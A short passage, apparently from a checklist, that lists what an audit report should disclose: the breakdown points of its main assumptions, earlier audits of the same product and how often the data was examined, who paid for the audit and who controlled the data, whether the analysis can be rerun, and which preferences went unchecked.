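- the breakdown point of each main assumption, and the frontier where two could fail together;
- every earlier audit of the same product, the number of times anyone looked at the data, and the total shift since the first version;
- who paid for the audit, who controlled the data, and whether others can rerun the analysis;
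- the preferences that the audit could not check, and any restrictions that stand in for the missing evidence.
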